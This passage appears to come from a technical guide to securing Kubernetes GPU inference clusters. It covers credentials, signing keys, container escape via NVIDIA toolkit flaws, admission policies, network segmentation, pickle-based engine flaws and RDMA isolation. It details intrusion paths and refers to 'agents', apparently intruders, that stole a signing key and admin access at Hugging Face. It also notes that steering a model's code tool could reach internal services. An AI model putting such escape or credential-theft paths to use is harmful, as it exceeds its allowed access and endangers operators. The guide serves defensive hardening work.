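Giving each cluster its own credential helps only if the credentials are also stored separately. If the management tool keeps both in one secret, an intruder who reads that secret can access both clusters. One solution is to run a copy of the tool in each cluster with only that cluster's credential, but the operator then has to update two copies and loses the single console. Another is to have the tool request a short-lived credential for one cluster at a time. This keeps the console, but an intruder who compromises the tool could still reach both clusters.

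noze suggests that operators ask which accounts belong to Kubernetes' unrestricted administrator group, *system:masters*, and why. It adds that having to look up the answer is itself a bad sign. An automated tool should almost never be in that group, since it can do its job with a role that lists the actions it needs. Another warning sign is the same credential appearing in the access logs of two clusters.

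### Signing keys

A signing key, like the one the agents took from Hugging Face's stored secrets, needs stronger protection than the tokens it signs. A stolen token gives an intruder one identity until it expires, but a stolen key lets the intruder forge tokens for many identities for as long as other services trust the key. The service that normally issues tokens has no record of the forged ones.

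Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped, because the control plane decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission. Such encryption protects against someone who steals a disk. Amazon's managed service already applies it by default in recent versions of Kubernetes, as trackr.live points out.

A better design keeps the key in a key-management service or a hardware module that signs tokens on request and never releases the key, so an intruder can't copy it. But if the token issuer is allowed to request a signature on anything, an intruder who takes over the issuer can do the same. trackr.live therefore recommends putting a small service in front of the key to check each signing request and refuse, for example, a token for an administrator or one that lasts a month.

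Signing tokens through the provider's key service is slower because each signature requires a network request, and the provider limits how many requests an account can make. If the key service fails, no one can get a new token, and services start to fail as their old tokens expire. Very short token lifetimes make both problems worse because they require more signatures and leave less time to recover, so an operator with thousands of pods may reasonably choose one-hour tokens over five-minute ones.

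Until the new design is ready, trackr.live suggests moving the token issuer to its own nodes and setting an alarm on any attempt to read the secret that holds the signing key. Separate nodes keep the key's mounted copy away from exposed workloads. The alarm would not detect an intruder who has root on the issuer's node and reads the copy there. After the move, the clearest sign of failure is a token that a service accepts but that does not appear in the issuer's records. Even after a stolen key is replaced, services may keep trusting a cached copy of the old one for hours.

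### Unused identities

Deleting unused identities comes last because each deletion removes little risk, but the work is simple and makes the fleet easier to map. An intruder can use an unused identity without disrupting legitimate activity, and no team would notice a change. The identity may also still have permissions that seemed reasonable for a project that has since ended.

The risk is deleting an identity that is rarely used but still needed. A backup cluster's identity, for example, may do nothing until the main cluster fails. The operator should choose an observation period longer than the longest gap between runs of any regular task. For yearly jobs, that means checking more than a year of logs or asking the team that owns the identity. It is safer to disable an identity first and delete it some weeks later. If something tries to log in with the disabled identity during that time,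 either someone has forgotten a legitimate task or an intruder has found an old key.

Old identities build up again unless someone is responsible for removing them. If the operator creates an identity in the template that deploys a service, removing the service can remove the identity too. Identities that people create by hand during an incident or an experiment need an owner and an end date. If the number of identities keeps growing while the number of services stays the same, the cleanup has stopped working.

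## Keeping a compromised container away from its host

Giving every pod a narrow identity helps much less if an intruder can escape the container, because the node holds the credentials of all the pods it runs. An operator can make escape harder by using stronger isolation and rejecting pods configured with dangerous access to the node, although GPUs complicate both measures.

### What an escape gives an intruder

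Containers on a node share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which keeps them separate. Linux namespaces give the programs in each container their own view of the files, the network and other running programs. Cgroups limit the memory and processor time those programs can use. A flaw in the kernel can let an attacker escape from a container and take over the host, according to *TrEnv-X* (2025).

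An intruder who escapes the container with root privileges can read the service account tokens of every pod on the node, the storage mounted there, and the memory of every running program, including prompts and model weights. They can also use the node's GPUs and request new tokens with the node's identity.

In the example fleet, each server runs one model, so the other pods on a node are mostly add-ons for storage, monitoring and GPU management. Their tokens often grant more access than the inference pod's token. If the operator has given the inference pod no token, escaping the container may be the intruder's best way to get one.

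### Why GPUs weaken the boundary

An inference engine constantly sends commands to the GPU driver. Watson and Jones (2025) describe GPU drivers as very large and complex, with much of their code running with full kernel privileges for speed. A bug in the parts that a container can reach could give an intruder control of the whole node, and the operator can't close this path without cutting the engine off from its GPUs.

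Before the engine starts, a program also has to make the GPU and its driver libraries available inside the container. On many systems this program is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with high privileges on the node while it handles files from a container image that a stranger may have built.

Operators often weaken the boundary further through pod settings. They may run a GPU pod in privileged mode or give it access to the node's network, shared memory, or a directory on the node's disk where weights are cached, sometimes only because someone copied a template with that setting.

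Sharma and Sedai write that GPU nodes in Azure's managed Kubernetes service run privileged "by architectural necessity", and that an intruder in a container therefore often has access to the node without having to escape the container. They don't say how many pods this applies to, and their data comes from one provider.

Other systems suggest that fewer GPU containers need high privileges. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a sandbox that runs PyTorch and large language models while giving them only three kinds of GPU device file. Kata Containers runs pods in virtual machines, and in its guide a pod requests a GPU much as it requests memory. The sample pod doesn't ask for privileged mode. The programs that need high privileges are mainly the add-ons that NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs on each node for jobs such as switching a GPU between drivers. Cluster operators should therefore expect a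 few privileged add-ons on every GPU node, but treat a privileged inference pod as a mistake until someone shows why it needs those privileges.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

In 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a toolkit flaw that researchers at Wiz had found. When the toolkit prepares a container, it attaches driver files at particular locations. The vulnerable versions first checked that every location was inside the container and then attached the files one at a time. Attaching one file could change where a later location led, so a location that had passed the check could end up outside the container. A malicious image could use this time-of-check to time-of-use flaw to attach the node's file system inside the container.

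At the Black Hat conference in 2025, Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two of the Wiz researchers, described testing the flaw on two companies that run customers' containers. At Replicate, which hosts AI models, they escaped to the node and found the password to a request queue that many customers' models shared. At Paperspace, a service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, the node held Kubernetes credentials that allowed listing more than 700 nodes and reading stored secrets.

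The conference slides list access to Replicate customers' prompts and results as a potential impact, and the DigitalOcean example shows the researchers' own test container. But Wiz later wrote that such flaws had "allowed access to sensitive customer data" at both companies. Either way, the escape itself reached only one node at each company, and the credentials on that node determined how much further an intruder could go.

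To exploit this flaw, an attacker must control the container image. An intruder who can only run code inside an engine would first have to get a malicious image started, for example by using a registry key with write access. The flaw is therefore most dangerous for services that run strangers' containers, though it gives everyone else another reason to protect the registry.

NVIDIA has since had to fix similar flaws several times.

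| Flaw | Made public | Last affected toolkit version | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-0132 | 2024 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The February 2025 flaw bypassed an earlier fix, according to Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Container Toolkit · CVE-2025-23359*. The July 2025 flaw was in the hooks, small programs that the toolkit runs while a container starts. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* covers it and a second flaw fixed in the same version. The 2026 flaw was another time-of-check mistake. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators have to update. More flaws may follow. huntr's *nvidia-container-toolkit*, where researchers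 submit flaws for a reward, lists several escape reports from March and May 2026, although those are duplicates or still awaiting review.

Updating the toolkit can take longer than it should because it can reach nodes through the GPU Operator, an operating system package or a cloud provider's machine image. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates that system's fix to July 20, 19 days after the flaw became public. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* specify 26.3.1 for the first general release of its confidential-container design. Cluster operators should check the version on each node instead of assuming that a recommended set of versions is safe.

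### Stronger isolation and its cost

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise against using containers as the only security barrier. The main options differ in what an intruder would still need in order to reach the host, and an operator can combine several of them.

| Option | What an intruder needs to reach the node | Main cost | GPU support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardened container | A flaw in the kernel, GPU driver or toolkit | Very little | Full |
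| User-space kernel | A flaw in the driver functions it passes on, or in the sandbox and its outer filter | Slower system calls | Selected GPUs and drivers |
| Lightweight virtual machine | A flaw in the virtualization layer | From almost nothing to 13% in tests | Whole GPUs |
| One tenant per node | An ordinary escape, but no other tenant is there | Idle GPUs | Full |
| Partitioned GPU | An ordinary escape, because partitions share a driver | A smaller share of the GPU for each tenant | High-end data-centre GPUs |
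| Confidential computing | The same as for a virtual machine | 1% to about 39% of throughput in tests | Recent GPUs |

A hardened container runs its program as an ordinary user, without special kernel privileges, and blocks system calls (requests to the kernel) that the program doesn't need. These restrictions are a sensible minimum for every inference pod, though the pod still depends on the node's kernel for isolation.

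**User-space kernels.** Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program in the container and the node's kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, and a filter limits it to a few calls to the node's kernel. The gVisor documentation lists two serious Linux and container flaws that this design blocks. However, gVisor forwards the GPU commands it supports directly to the node's driver, so flaws in how the driver handles them remain exploitable. It blocks other GPU commands.

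gVisor's developers report a negligible slowdown for work that happens mostly on the GPU. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) notes that system calls do become slower, and moving data can too. *nvproxy*, a change to gVisor's code, fixed a problem under one memory setting that had cut some copies from GPU to main memory from about 10.8 to 5.1 GB per second. The larger obstacle for many fleets is compatibility. gVisor supports the driver versions in Google's managed Kubernetes service and may not work with GPUs in other Kubernetes environments.

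**Lightweight virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the processor's hardware separates from the node's kernel. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine that controls its GPUs directly and runs the GPU driver inside it. An intruder who exploits the driver or escapes the container therefore reaches only that virtual machine, and would need another flaw to reach the node.

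Firecracker, the small virtual machine that Amazon built for short cloud functions, doesn't support GPUs, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). Kata can give a pod one GPU or, on suitable servers, all eight. Kata adds some start-up time, but this rarely matters for inference. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) found that attaching a GPU to an ordinary container already takes over 1.5 seconds, and loading a large model takes much longer.

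Measurements of how much virtual machines slow GPU work vary. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found an average slowdown of 13% when virtual machines used GPUs directly, and the slowdown grew with the number of GPUs. Those tests measured training on old V100 GPUs, and much of the slowdown came from preparing data on the CPU. dstack found nearly identical inference speed with and without a virtual machine on a single AMD MI300X, in a test supported by a company that rents such machines. Neither result reliably predicts the slowdown on a modern eight-GPU inference server, so an operator should test the actual workload.

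Reserving a node for one tenant leaves an intruder who escapes the container no other customer's pods to take over, though it doesn't make escape harder. The cost depends on how busy the tenant keeps the node. In a single-developer case study by Peng and colleagues, running a model on shared GPUs cost 40.1% less than buying the same work from an API, while reserving the GPUs cost 43.8% more. Dedicated GPUs were therefore about 2.4 times as expensive as shared ones (1.438 / 0.599). An operator whose models already fill whole servers would pay almost nothing extra if each copy serves only one tenant. Cluster add-ons still run on every node, though, and an intruder can take their tokens.

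**Partitioned GPUs.** NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into parts with separate memory and computing units. This keeps tenants from reading each other's GPU memory, but their containers still share the node's kernel and driver. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, also share the counters used to decide when to move data into GPU memory. By timing these moves, a program in one partition could identify the language model running in another with around 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens it processed to within about five on average. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could also use the moves to send each other roughly 8,500 bits per second.

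NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, because the leaks are coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the fast NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. The shared driver is a much bigger concern for lateral movement, because these leaks don't reveal prompt text or give control of the node.

Virtual machines can leak information too. *NVBleed* (2025) describes signals passing between virtual machines on the same server that have separate GPUs, if NVLink still connects those GPUs.

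Confidential computing mainly protects a workload from its host rather than the host from the workload. It encrypts a virtual machine's main memory and shields its GPU memory, so that an intruder with root on the node can't read the weights and prompts inside. It doesn't protect a workload that the intruder has already entered, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

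A cluster administrator may also be able to get into a confidential virtual machine. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kubernetes lets administrators run commands inside one. An intruder with administrator rights, like the agents at Hugging Face, could do the same. The paper's design gives decryption keys only to a program that has proved it is the approved one, and disables memory dumps.

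The measured costs vary widely:

- On one H100 GPU, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured throughput losses of 15.0% for a small model and 17.5% for a larger one. They report these as gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Those figures are useful for planning, since they give the extra hardware needed: a service that fills 100 servers would need about 121 if it lost as much as the larger model.
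- On an H200, Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. Their latency results suggest that they also divide by the slower speed, which would make the losses about 39% and 26%.
- On the newer B300, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses from 1.1% to 27.6%, depending on the workload.

Yin and Wang explain much of this variation. In confidential mode the GPU computes at almost full speed, but data moves between it and the virtual machine through a slow encrypted channel that handles one transfer at a time. A service that keeps its data on the GPU therefore slows down little, while one that restores KV cache from main memory slows down a lot. In one test of the latter, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and stopping vLLM from overlapping transfers brought it back to 413. Most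 of these results come from single runs and none covers RDMA between servers, so they are weak evidence about a model split across four machines.

In the example fleet, hardened containers would be a reasonable choice for cluster A, where each copy of the model already occupies four whole servers. In cluster B, it would be reasonable to use virtual machines for any service that runs customers' code or unfamiliar models. Confidential computing is worth using mainly when the operator has to protect weights or prompts from the node itself.

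### Refusing dangerous pods

Stronger isolation doesn't help if an intruder can start a new pod without it. An admission policy prevents this by having the control plane reject pods configured with dangerous access. Kubernetes has a built-in policy with three levels, and an operator chooses one for each namespace. The middle level, baseline, rejects pods that are privileged, mount the node's disk or use the node's network. The strictest level, restricted, also requires programs to run as ordinary users.

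The operator should first have Kubernetes log what the policy would block, without blocking it. This trial should include upgrading a driver and replacing a node, because some add-ons request high privileges only then. Enforcing the policy too early can stop GPUs from working on every new node.

Many of the inference pods on the resulting list won't need an exception. A pod that uses privileged mode to access its GPU can request the GPU through Kubernetes instead. One that uses the node's shared memory can use its own memory-backed volume, and one that reads weights from the node's disk can use a read-only storage volume. Pods that use the node's network to exchange data between GPU servers are harder to change and may need an exception until the operator can give them a separate network connection.

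The remaining exceptions should mostly be add-ons. On a GPU node, these typically include the programs that install drivers, configure GPUs and report them to Kubernetes, along with storage, network and monitoring agents. For each add-on, the operator should record the image, the account, the exact access it needs, the reason and the person responsible. Kubernetes's built-in security levels are too broad for exceptions this narrow, so the operator needs an additional rule that allows, for example, one approved image to mount one directory.

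Add-on accounts should not be able to create pods. An add-on that runs on every node seldom needs this right, because Kubernetes normally creates its pods. Add-on accounts also should not be able to create or edit deployments and jobs, which Kubernetes turns into pods, or run commands inside existing privileged pods. A central controller such as the GPU Operator's does need to create workloads. It can run on a node without inference servers, so that an intruder who escapes from an inference container doesn't find its token there.

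### How exceptions undo the rule

Suppose cluster B enforces the policy everywhere except in one namespace, where the GPU add-ons run. A storage driver in another namespace has permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. An intruder who takes the driver's token can't start a privileged pod in the inference servers' namespace, but can start one in the exempt namespace and choose any of the 100 nodes for it. The policy therefore gives almost no protection against this intruder, even though it exempts only one namespace. The storage driver in the July 2026 intrusion had the same permission, so a policy with one exempt namespace might not have stopped the agents.

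Exempting an account instead of a namespace has a similar problem if the account's token is on every node. Permission to edit a namespace's labels can be just as dangerous, because a label sets the namespace's policy level. Even a read-only exception can be too broad. A log collector needs only the log directory, but if it mounts the node's whole disk, it could read the tokens of every pod on that node.

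An operator can find these gaps by listing, for each exempt namespace, every account that can create pods in it or change its labels. The list should contain little more than Kubernetes' own controllers, the deployment tool and a few administrators. The operator can also use each add-on's account to submit a harmless privileged pod as a dry run in every namespace and confirm that the control plane rejects it. This test is worth repeating after every add-on upgrade, since a new version may have a broader role.

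## Dividing the network, including traffic between GPU servers

An intruder inside a well-isolated container can still open network connections. In most Kubernetes clusters, those connections can reach every other pod, so a single flaw in an inference engine can let the intruder compromise every server that runs it. Network segmentation limits this by dividing the network so that each system can reach only the systems it needs.

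A GPU server usually sits on four networks. One carries requests and other everyday traffic, one connects to storage, one links the GPUs in different servers, and one lets administrators manage the hardware. An eight-GPU server often has a high-speed network card for each GPU, another card or two for requests and storage, and a small port for management. Firewall rules on one network don't affect the others, so an operator who filters only the everyday traffic may leave three other paths between servers.

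### Default-deny rules for ordinary traffic

A default-deny rule blocks every connection that the operator hasn't allowed. In Kubernetes, the operator writes network policies, which select pods by their labels and list the connections those pods may make or accept. Once any policy covers a pod's incoming traffic, the cluster's network software drops all incoming connections that no policy allows. Outgoing traffic works the same way. Some network software doesn't support policies, in which case the control plane still accepts them, but nothing enforces them and no error appears.

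The operator first records real connections for a few weeks, a period that should include a model update and a switch to backup systems. They then compare the record with how the service is supposed to work, because rules copied straight from the record would also allow traffic from a forgotten tool or an intruder already in the network.

Rules should name workloads instead of addresses, because a pod gets a new address each time it restarts. In cluster A of the example fleet, the deployment template can give each copy of the large model its own label and let the four pods with that label connect to each other. Cluster B needs only one policy because its servers don't need to contact each other.

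Suppose each server opens a connection to the request queue, takes work from it and sends replies back the same way. The table counts connections by direction, so two servers that can contact each other count as two connections.

| From | To | Allowed before | Allowed after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers in cluster A | Other servers in cluster A | 9,900 | 300 |
| Servers in cluster B | Other servers in cluster B | 9,900 | 0 |
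| All servers | Request queue | 200 | 200 |
| All servers | Model store | 200 | 200 |
| All servers | DNS, which turns names into addresses | 200 | 200 |
| Monitoring system | All servers | 200 | 200 |
| All servers | Image registry | 200 | 0 |
| All servers | Their cluster's control plane | 200 | 0 |
| Total | | 21,000 | 1,100 |

The pods don't need access to the registry, because the node downloads images for them. Most engines don't need access to the control plane either, though software that uses it to coordinate workers needs an exception. The nodes need access to both. Pod policies don't cover traffic from the nodes, so the operator has to limit that traffic with a firewall on each node or in the cloud network.

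The rules remove about 95% of the connections. Before the change, an intruder with a working exploit for the engine could directly attack all 100 servers in a cluster. Afterwards, the same exploit reaches four servers in cluster A and only the first one in cluster B.

Kubernetes has no trial mode for its standard network policies, although some network software can log what a rule would have blocked. Without that feature, it is sensible to enforce the rules first on one small model in cluster B, then on the rest of cluster B, and then on one group of four in cluster A. A blocked connection usually times out instead of returning an error, so a mistake in the rules can look like a slow network. Existing connections may also stay open after a new rule takes effect, so the operator should restart the pods before testing it.

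The policies rely on pod labels, so an account that can edit a pod's labels, or set them when creating a pod, can give that pod another group's network access.

### Outbound connections

Once the weights are in an internal store, most engines don't need to contact the internet. Blocking outbound connections makes it harder for an intruder to download tools, control the server remotely or copy the weights out.

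Where some outbound traffic must be allowed, limiting its speed also helps. Copying out a private model as large as Kimi K3, at 1,561 GB, would take about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second. The slower rate gives the operator much more time to notice.

Some services need outside connections, for example to fetch an image that a user has linked to. A separate proxy without credentials can fetch it, so the engine's pod needs to reach only the proxy. The proxy can also check domain names, which standard Kubernetes policies can't do. Those policies work with IP addresses, and large websites change theirs often. The operator should also limit which names the engine's pods can look up, since an intruder can hide small amounts of data in DNS requests to an outside domain.

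Tools that run code need particular care. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python in a Docker container, which has no network isolation by default. A user who can steer the model may therefore be able to run code that contacts internal services, including vLLM's own unprotected ports. Docker starts this container outside Kubernetes, so the cluster's policies may not apply to it.

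Attackers can still steal credentials when outbound connections are blocked. The program they sent to the LiteLLM decoy would have returned the credentials in the normal reply, over a connection that the service needs.

### The storage network

Inference servers read weights from shared storage, and many also keep KV cache there. *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module* (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026) describes software for such a store, which sends items of tens to hundreds of megabytes over RDMA.

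On this network, GPU servers should be able to connect to storage but not to each other. Storage servers rarely need to open connections to GPU servers. Some file-sharing systems accept a client's address or the user ID it supplies as proof of identity, so being on the storage network can be enough to gain access. The storage system itself should enforce read-only access to the weights, because an intruder with root on a GPU server could change a read-only setting there.

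Shared folders can also undo the separation between servers. vLLM saves compiled code and other files in cache folders and later loads them without checking for changes. Some of these files are in formats that can run code when loaded. If all 100 servers in cluster B used one writable cache folder, an intruder on one server could leave a harmful file for the others to load, without connecting to them. vLLM's guidance is to keep these folders private. Each server should have its own cache folder or a read-only copy from a trusted build.

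### vLLM's warning about its own traffic

Communication between vLLM nodes is "insecure by default", according to vLLM's security guide. This applies to PyTorch's messages, KV cache transfers and traffic between servers that share a model. PyTorch accepts these connections from anywhere without checks, so only network isolation keeps other machines out.

The warning matters even when a model runs on one server, because vLLM may still start TCPStore, a PyTorch coordination service. By default, TCPStore listens on every network the machine is connected to, so a server in cluster B could expose it on the request, storage and management networks. The operator should block these internal ports on every network except the one that needs them.

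vLLM's API key also protects less than its name suggests. It covers only certain functions of the web interface. Other functions on the same port let a caller run the model, pause it or update its weights without a key. A network rule can't tell these functions apart, so a monitoring system with permission to check a server's health could also pause it. vLLM recommends putting a proxy in front of the engine that forwards only approved functions. An optional second interface, which uses the gRPC protocol, has no login or encryption either and should accept only local or tightly restricted connections.

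Operators can use Ray to spread a model over several servers. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any of its nodes, and vLLM treats all of those nodes as equally trusted. If cluster A were a single Ray cluster, an attacker who could connect to it could run code on any of its 100 servers. The operator can limit this by running 25 separate Ray clusters of four servers each.

When vLLM uses Ray in this way, it can also copy nearly all of its lead process's environment variables to the other servers. A cloud key that the operator stored in one server's environment would then be on all four. vLLM lets the operator list variables to exclude, but keeping the key out of the environment is safer because the list can miss a newly added variable.

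Isolation doesn't encrypt traffic, so an operator whose rules require encryption between servers has to add it separately, for instance with an IPsec tunnel. Encrypting in software can slow the links that most affect the model's speed.

### A private address that wasn't private

A flaw in vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 could cause a server to ignore its operator's network settings, according to *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. The flaw affected only servers that used vLLM's older V0 engine with PyNcclPipe, a feature that moves KV cache between servers.

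The operator could give this feature a private address, and the developers intended it to accept connections only there. But the program used that address only for outgoing connections, and its TCPStore service listened on every network the server was connected to. Anyone on those networks could run code on the server by sending the service a malicious pickle object. Version 0.8.5 made the service listen only on the private address.

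The fix controls which network the service listens on but doesn't verify who is connecting, so an intruder on another server in the private network could still reach it. Listing the addresses each running container actually listens on is a more useful check than reading the settings.

### The LMCache flaw

LMCache is open-source software that lets vLLM and other engines store and reuse KV cache. In one mode, it runs as a separate server that many workers contact. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw that could let an attacker run code by sending that server a single message, without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that the flaw affected versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and that no fix existed.

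OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry from October 16, says version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw by replacing pickle with a format that allows only approved data types. The entry is partly machine-written, but another listing, vuln.today's *Lmcache*, also marks the flaw as patched. The new version changes the message format, so operators should plan to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

By default, the cache server accepted connections only from its own machine. Operators had to change this setting to share a cache between machines, and LMCache's example for Kubernetes did so by setting the server to listen on every network interface. Anyone who copied the example would have exposed the server to the whole cluster unless a network policy prevented it. The official container also ran the program as root. OffSeq reports that version 0.5.6 fixes the examples and the root setting.

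Upgrading may not close every hole. vuln.today lists four more LMCache flaws, made public on the same day, that it doesn't mark as patched. They let anyone on the network use management services without logging in, in some cases to read credentials from the program's settings or run scripts. The Hacker News reports that test versions of 0.5.6 restricted one of the management servers to local connections, but operators should still block access to the management services' ports from all but a few administrators' machines.

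### The same mistake in many engines

Both flaws come from combining pickle with a network connection that anyone can use. Pickle is convenient because it can turn almost any Python object into a message, but unpacking such a message is as dangerous as loading a pickle model file. Many engines send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without setting up a login for it.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how this problem spread. Oligo found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in several other engines. Developers had copied files between projects. For example, a vulnerable file in the SGLang engine began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but public records support its account of the cause.

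More cases have appeared since. In March 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two in SGLang. According to Orca Security, SGLang's message service listened on every network by default. In July, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a third in a backup feature for models that use expert parallelism (*CVE-2026-14890*, 2026). OSV describes similar flaws in vLLM's support for the Mooncake cache system (*CVE-2025-29783*, 2025) and in the engine KTransformers (*CVE-2026-26210*, 2026).

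| Software | Flaw | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM with Mooncake | CVE-2025-29783 | Version 0.8.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Check on each message, added after a May 2025 disclosure |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | A safer format replaced pickle |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Version 0.5.10 |
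| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | JSON replaced pickle, apparently from version 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Version 0.5.6 |

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that LMDeploy checked whether each message was of the expected type, but only after unpacking it. By then, any harmful code would already have run. MITRE's *CVE-2026-76850* links to the change that replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data.

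Some fixes protect against more intruders than others. TensorRT-LLM now requires the sender to prove that it holds a shared secret. This blocks servers without the secret, but a compromised partner server has it and can still send a harmful message. Replacing pickle also protects against a compromised partner, although that server can still send incorrect numbers.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a flaw in vLLM's V0 engine that affects deployments that split a model across servers. The developers decided not to fix it because the repair was invasive and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised users to secure the network instead. Oligo lists what appears to be the same flaw as fixed because the newer V1 engine isn't affected, but operators who still run V0 don't have a fix.

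In that flaw, the other servers open a connection to the lead server and unpack what it sends them, so blocking incoming connections to them wouldn't protect them from a compromised lead server.

### Why the operating system doesn't see RDMA

Rules in the operating system can do little about the fast links between GPU servers. Suppose a decode server needs KV cache from a prefill server. The transfer works roughly like this:

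1. The prefill server's engine asks the operating system to register an area of memory with the network card.
2. The card issues a remote key for that area.
3. The engine sends the key and the memory address to the decode server.
4. The decode server's card requests the data.
5. The prefill server's card checks the key and sends the data directly from memory, which can be the GPU's own.

The operating system helps with the setup but doesn't handle the packets that carry the data. Kubernetes network policies usually take effect in the operating system's kernel, so these packets bypass them. The packets also bypass many tools that record network traffic, so a log without suspicious connections isn't evidence that none took place.

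*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains the main risk of remote direct memory access (RDMA): anyone with a valid key and the matching address can read or write the memory that key covers without a further login. A leaked key, or one that covers too much memory, can therefore expose another tenant's data. *ReDMArk*, a 2021 paper cited in *MTRDMA* (2026), found that some network cards issued keys an attacker could predict.

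An engine can reduce the damage by registering only the memory it will share, making it read-only where possible, and cancelling the key after the transfer. Frequent registration takes time, so many programs register a large area once and keep it open.

### Controls that do apply to RDMA

The controls have to be in the network cards, the switches or the cabling. InfiniBand, a type of network built for RDMA, has such a control, called partitions. A central program, the subnet manager, gives each port one or more 16-bit partition keys. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate only if they share a partition and at least one is a full member of it.

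In cluster A, each copy of the large model can have its own partition. That makes 25 partitions, each with 32 ports if every GPU has its own network card. If storage is on the same network, another partition can include the storage servers as full members and the GPU servers as limited members. Every GPU server can then reach storage but can't use that partition to reach another GPU server.

Partitions barely slow the network, because InfiniBand packets carry a partition key anyway, but they make the cluster less flexible. When a server fails, its replacement can't join the group until the subnet manager has updated the partition. Copies of a model in separate partitions also can't read each other's KV cache directly. Alibaba's large savings came partly from sharing cache between servers, so a strict division could require considerably more machines.

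The operator should have the switches enforce the partitions too, since an intruder with root on a node may be able to change its network card's settings. The subnet manager also needs protection, because whoever controls it can change every partition. InfiniBand has a management key for this purpose. Without this key, an intruder with root on an ordinary node may be able to start a rival subnet manager.

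Many fleets run RDMA over Ethernet instead. Those packets have ordinary network addresses, so switches can filter them even though the operating system can't. But a switch rule based only on the server's address can't separate two pods that share it.

*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes two ways NVIDIA lets Kubernetes pods use an InfiniBand network card. Pods can share one RDMA device, which is simple but makes them hard to distinguish on the network. Alternatively, a feature called SR-IOV can divide the card into several virtual cards, each with its own partition, and give one to each pod. The choice makes little difference in cluster A, where one inference pod fills each server, but it matters much more where several tenants share a node.

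Cards from other makers may not have this feature. According to the paper, SR-IOV isn't available for Slingshot, a network used in many supercomputers. The paper's design extends Slingshot's existing access checks to recognise individual containers.

Researchers have built stricter systems. In Bedrock, both sides of a connection register it first, and a program on the switch forwards packets only from registered parties. sRDMA encrypts the traffic, so a machine without the key can't read it or join the connection.

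Another approach is to enforce the rules on a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and operating system. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* proposes moving the RDMA software onto such a card, where each tenant could have separate connections and short-lived keys. An intruder with root on the server then doesn't automatically control the card. But the paper claims only that this design could make the server harder to attack. The protection also depends on a setting that stops the server from reconfiguring its own card.

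| Control | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand partitions | Slower changes to groups, less cache sharing | The subnet manager can redraw them |
| Switch rules for RDMA over Ethernet | Limited space for rules on each switch | Pods with one address look the same |
| Registered connections, as in Bedrock | Programmable switches and a setup step | Still a research design |
| Encryption | Extra work for every packet | Each partner holds a key |
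| Data processing units | Expensive cards that also need patching | The server may be able to change the card's settings |
| A separate network for each tenant | More switches, and capacity that others can't borrow | The tenant's own servers can still reach each other |

For the example fleet, one partition per copy is a good starting point. A physically separate network makes sense for a tenant whose weights or prompts are valuable enough to justify hardware that may sit idle. Some newer systems also connect GPUs in different servers with NVLink. InfiniBand rules don't apply to NVLink, so it needs its own partitions.

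None of these controls separates the four servers that share a model, since they have to exchange data to work.

### The management network

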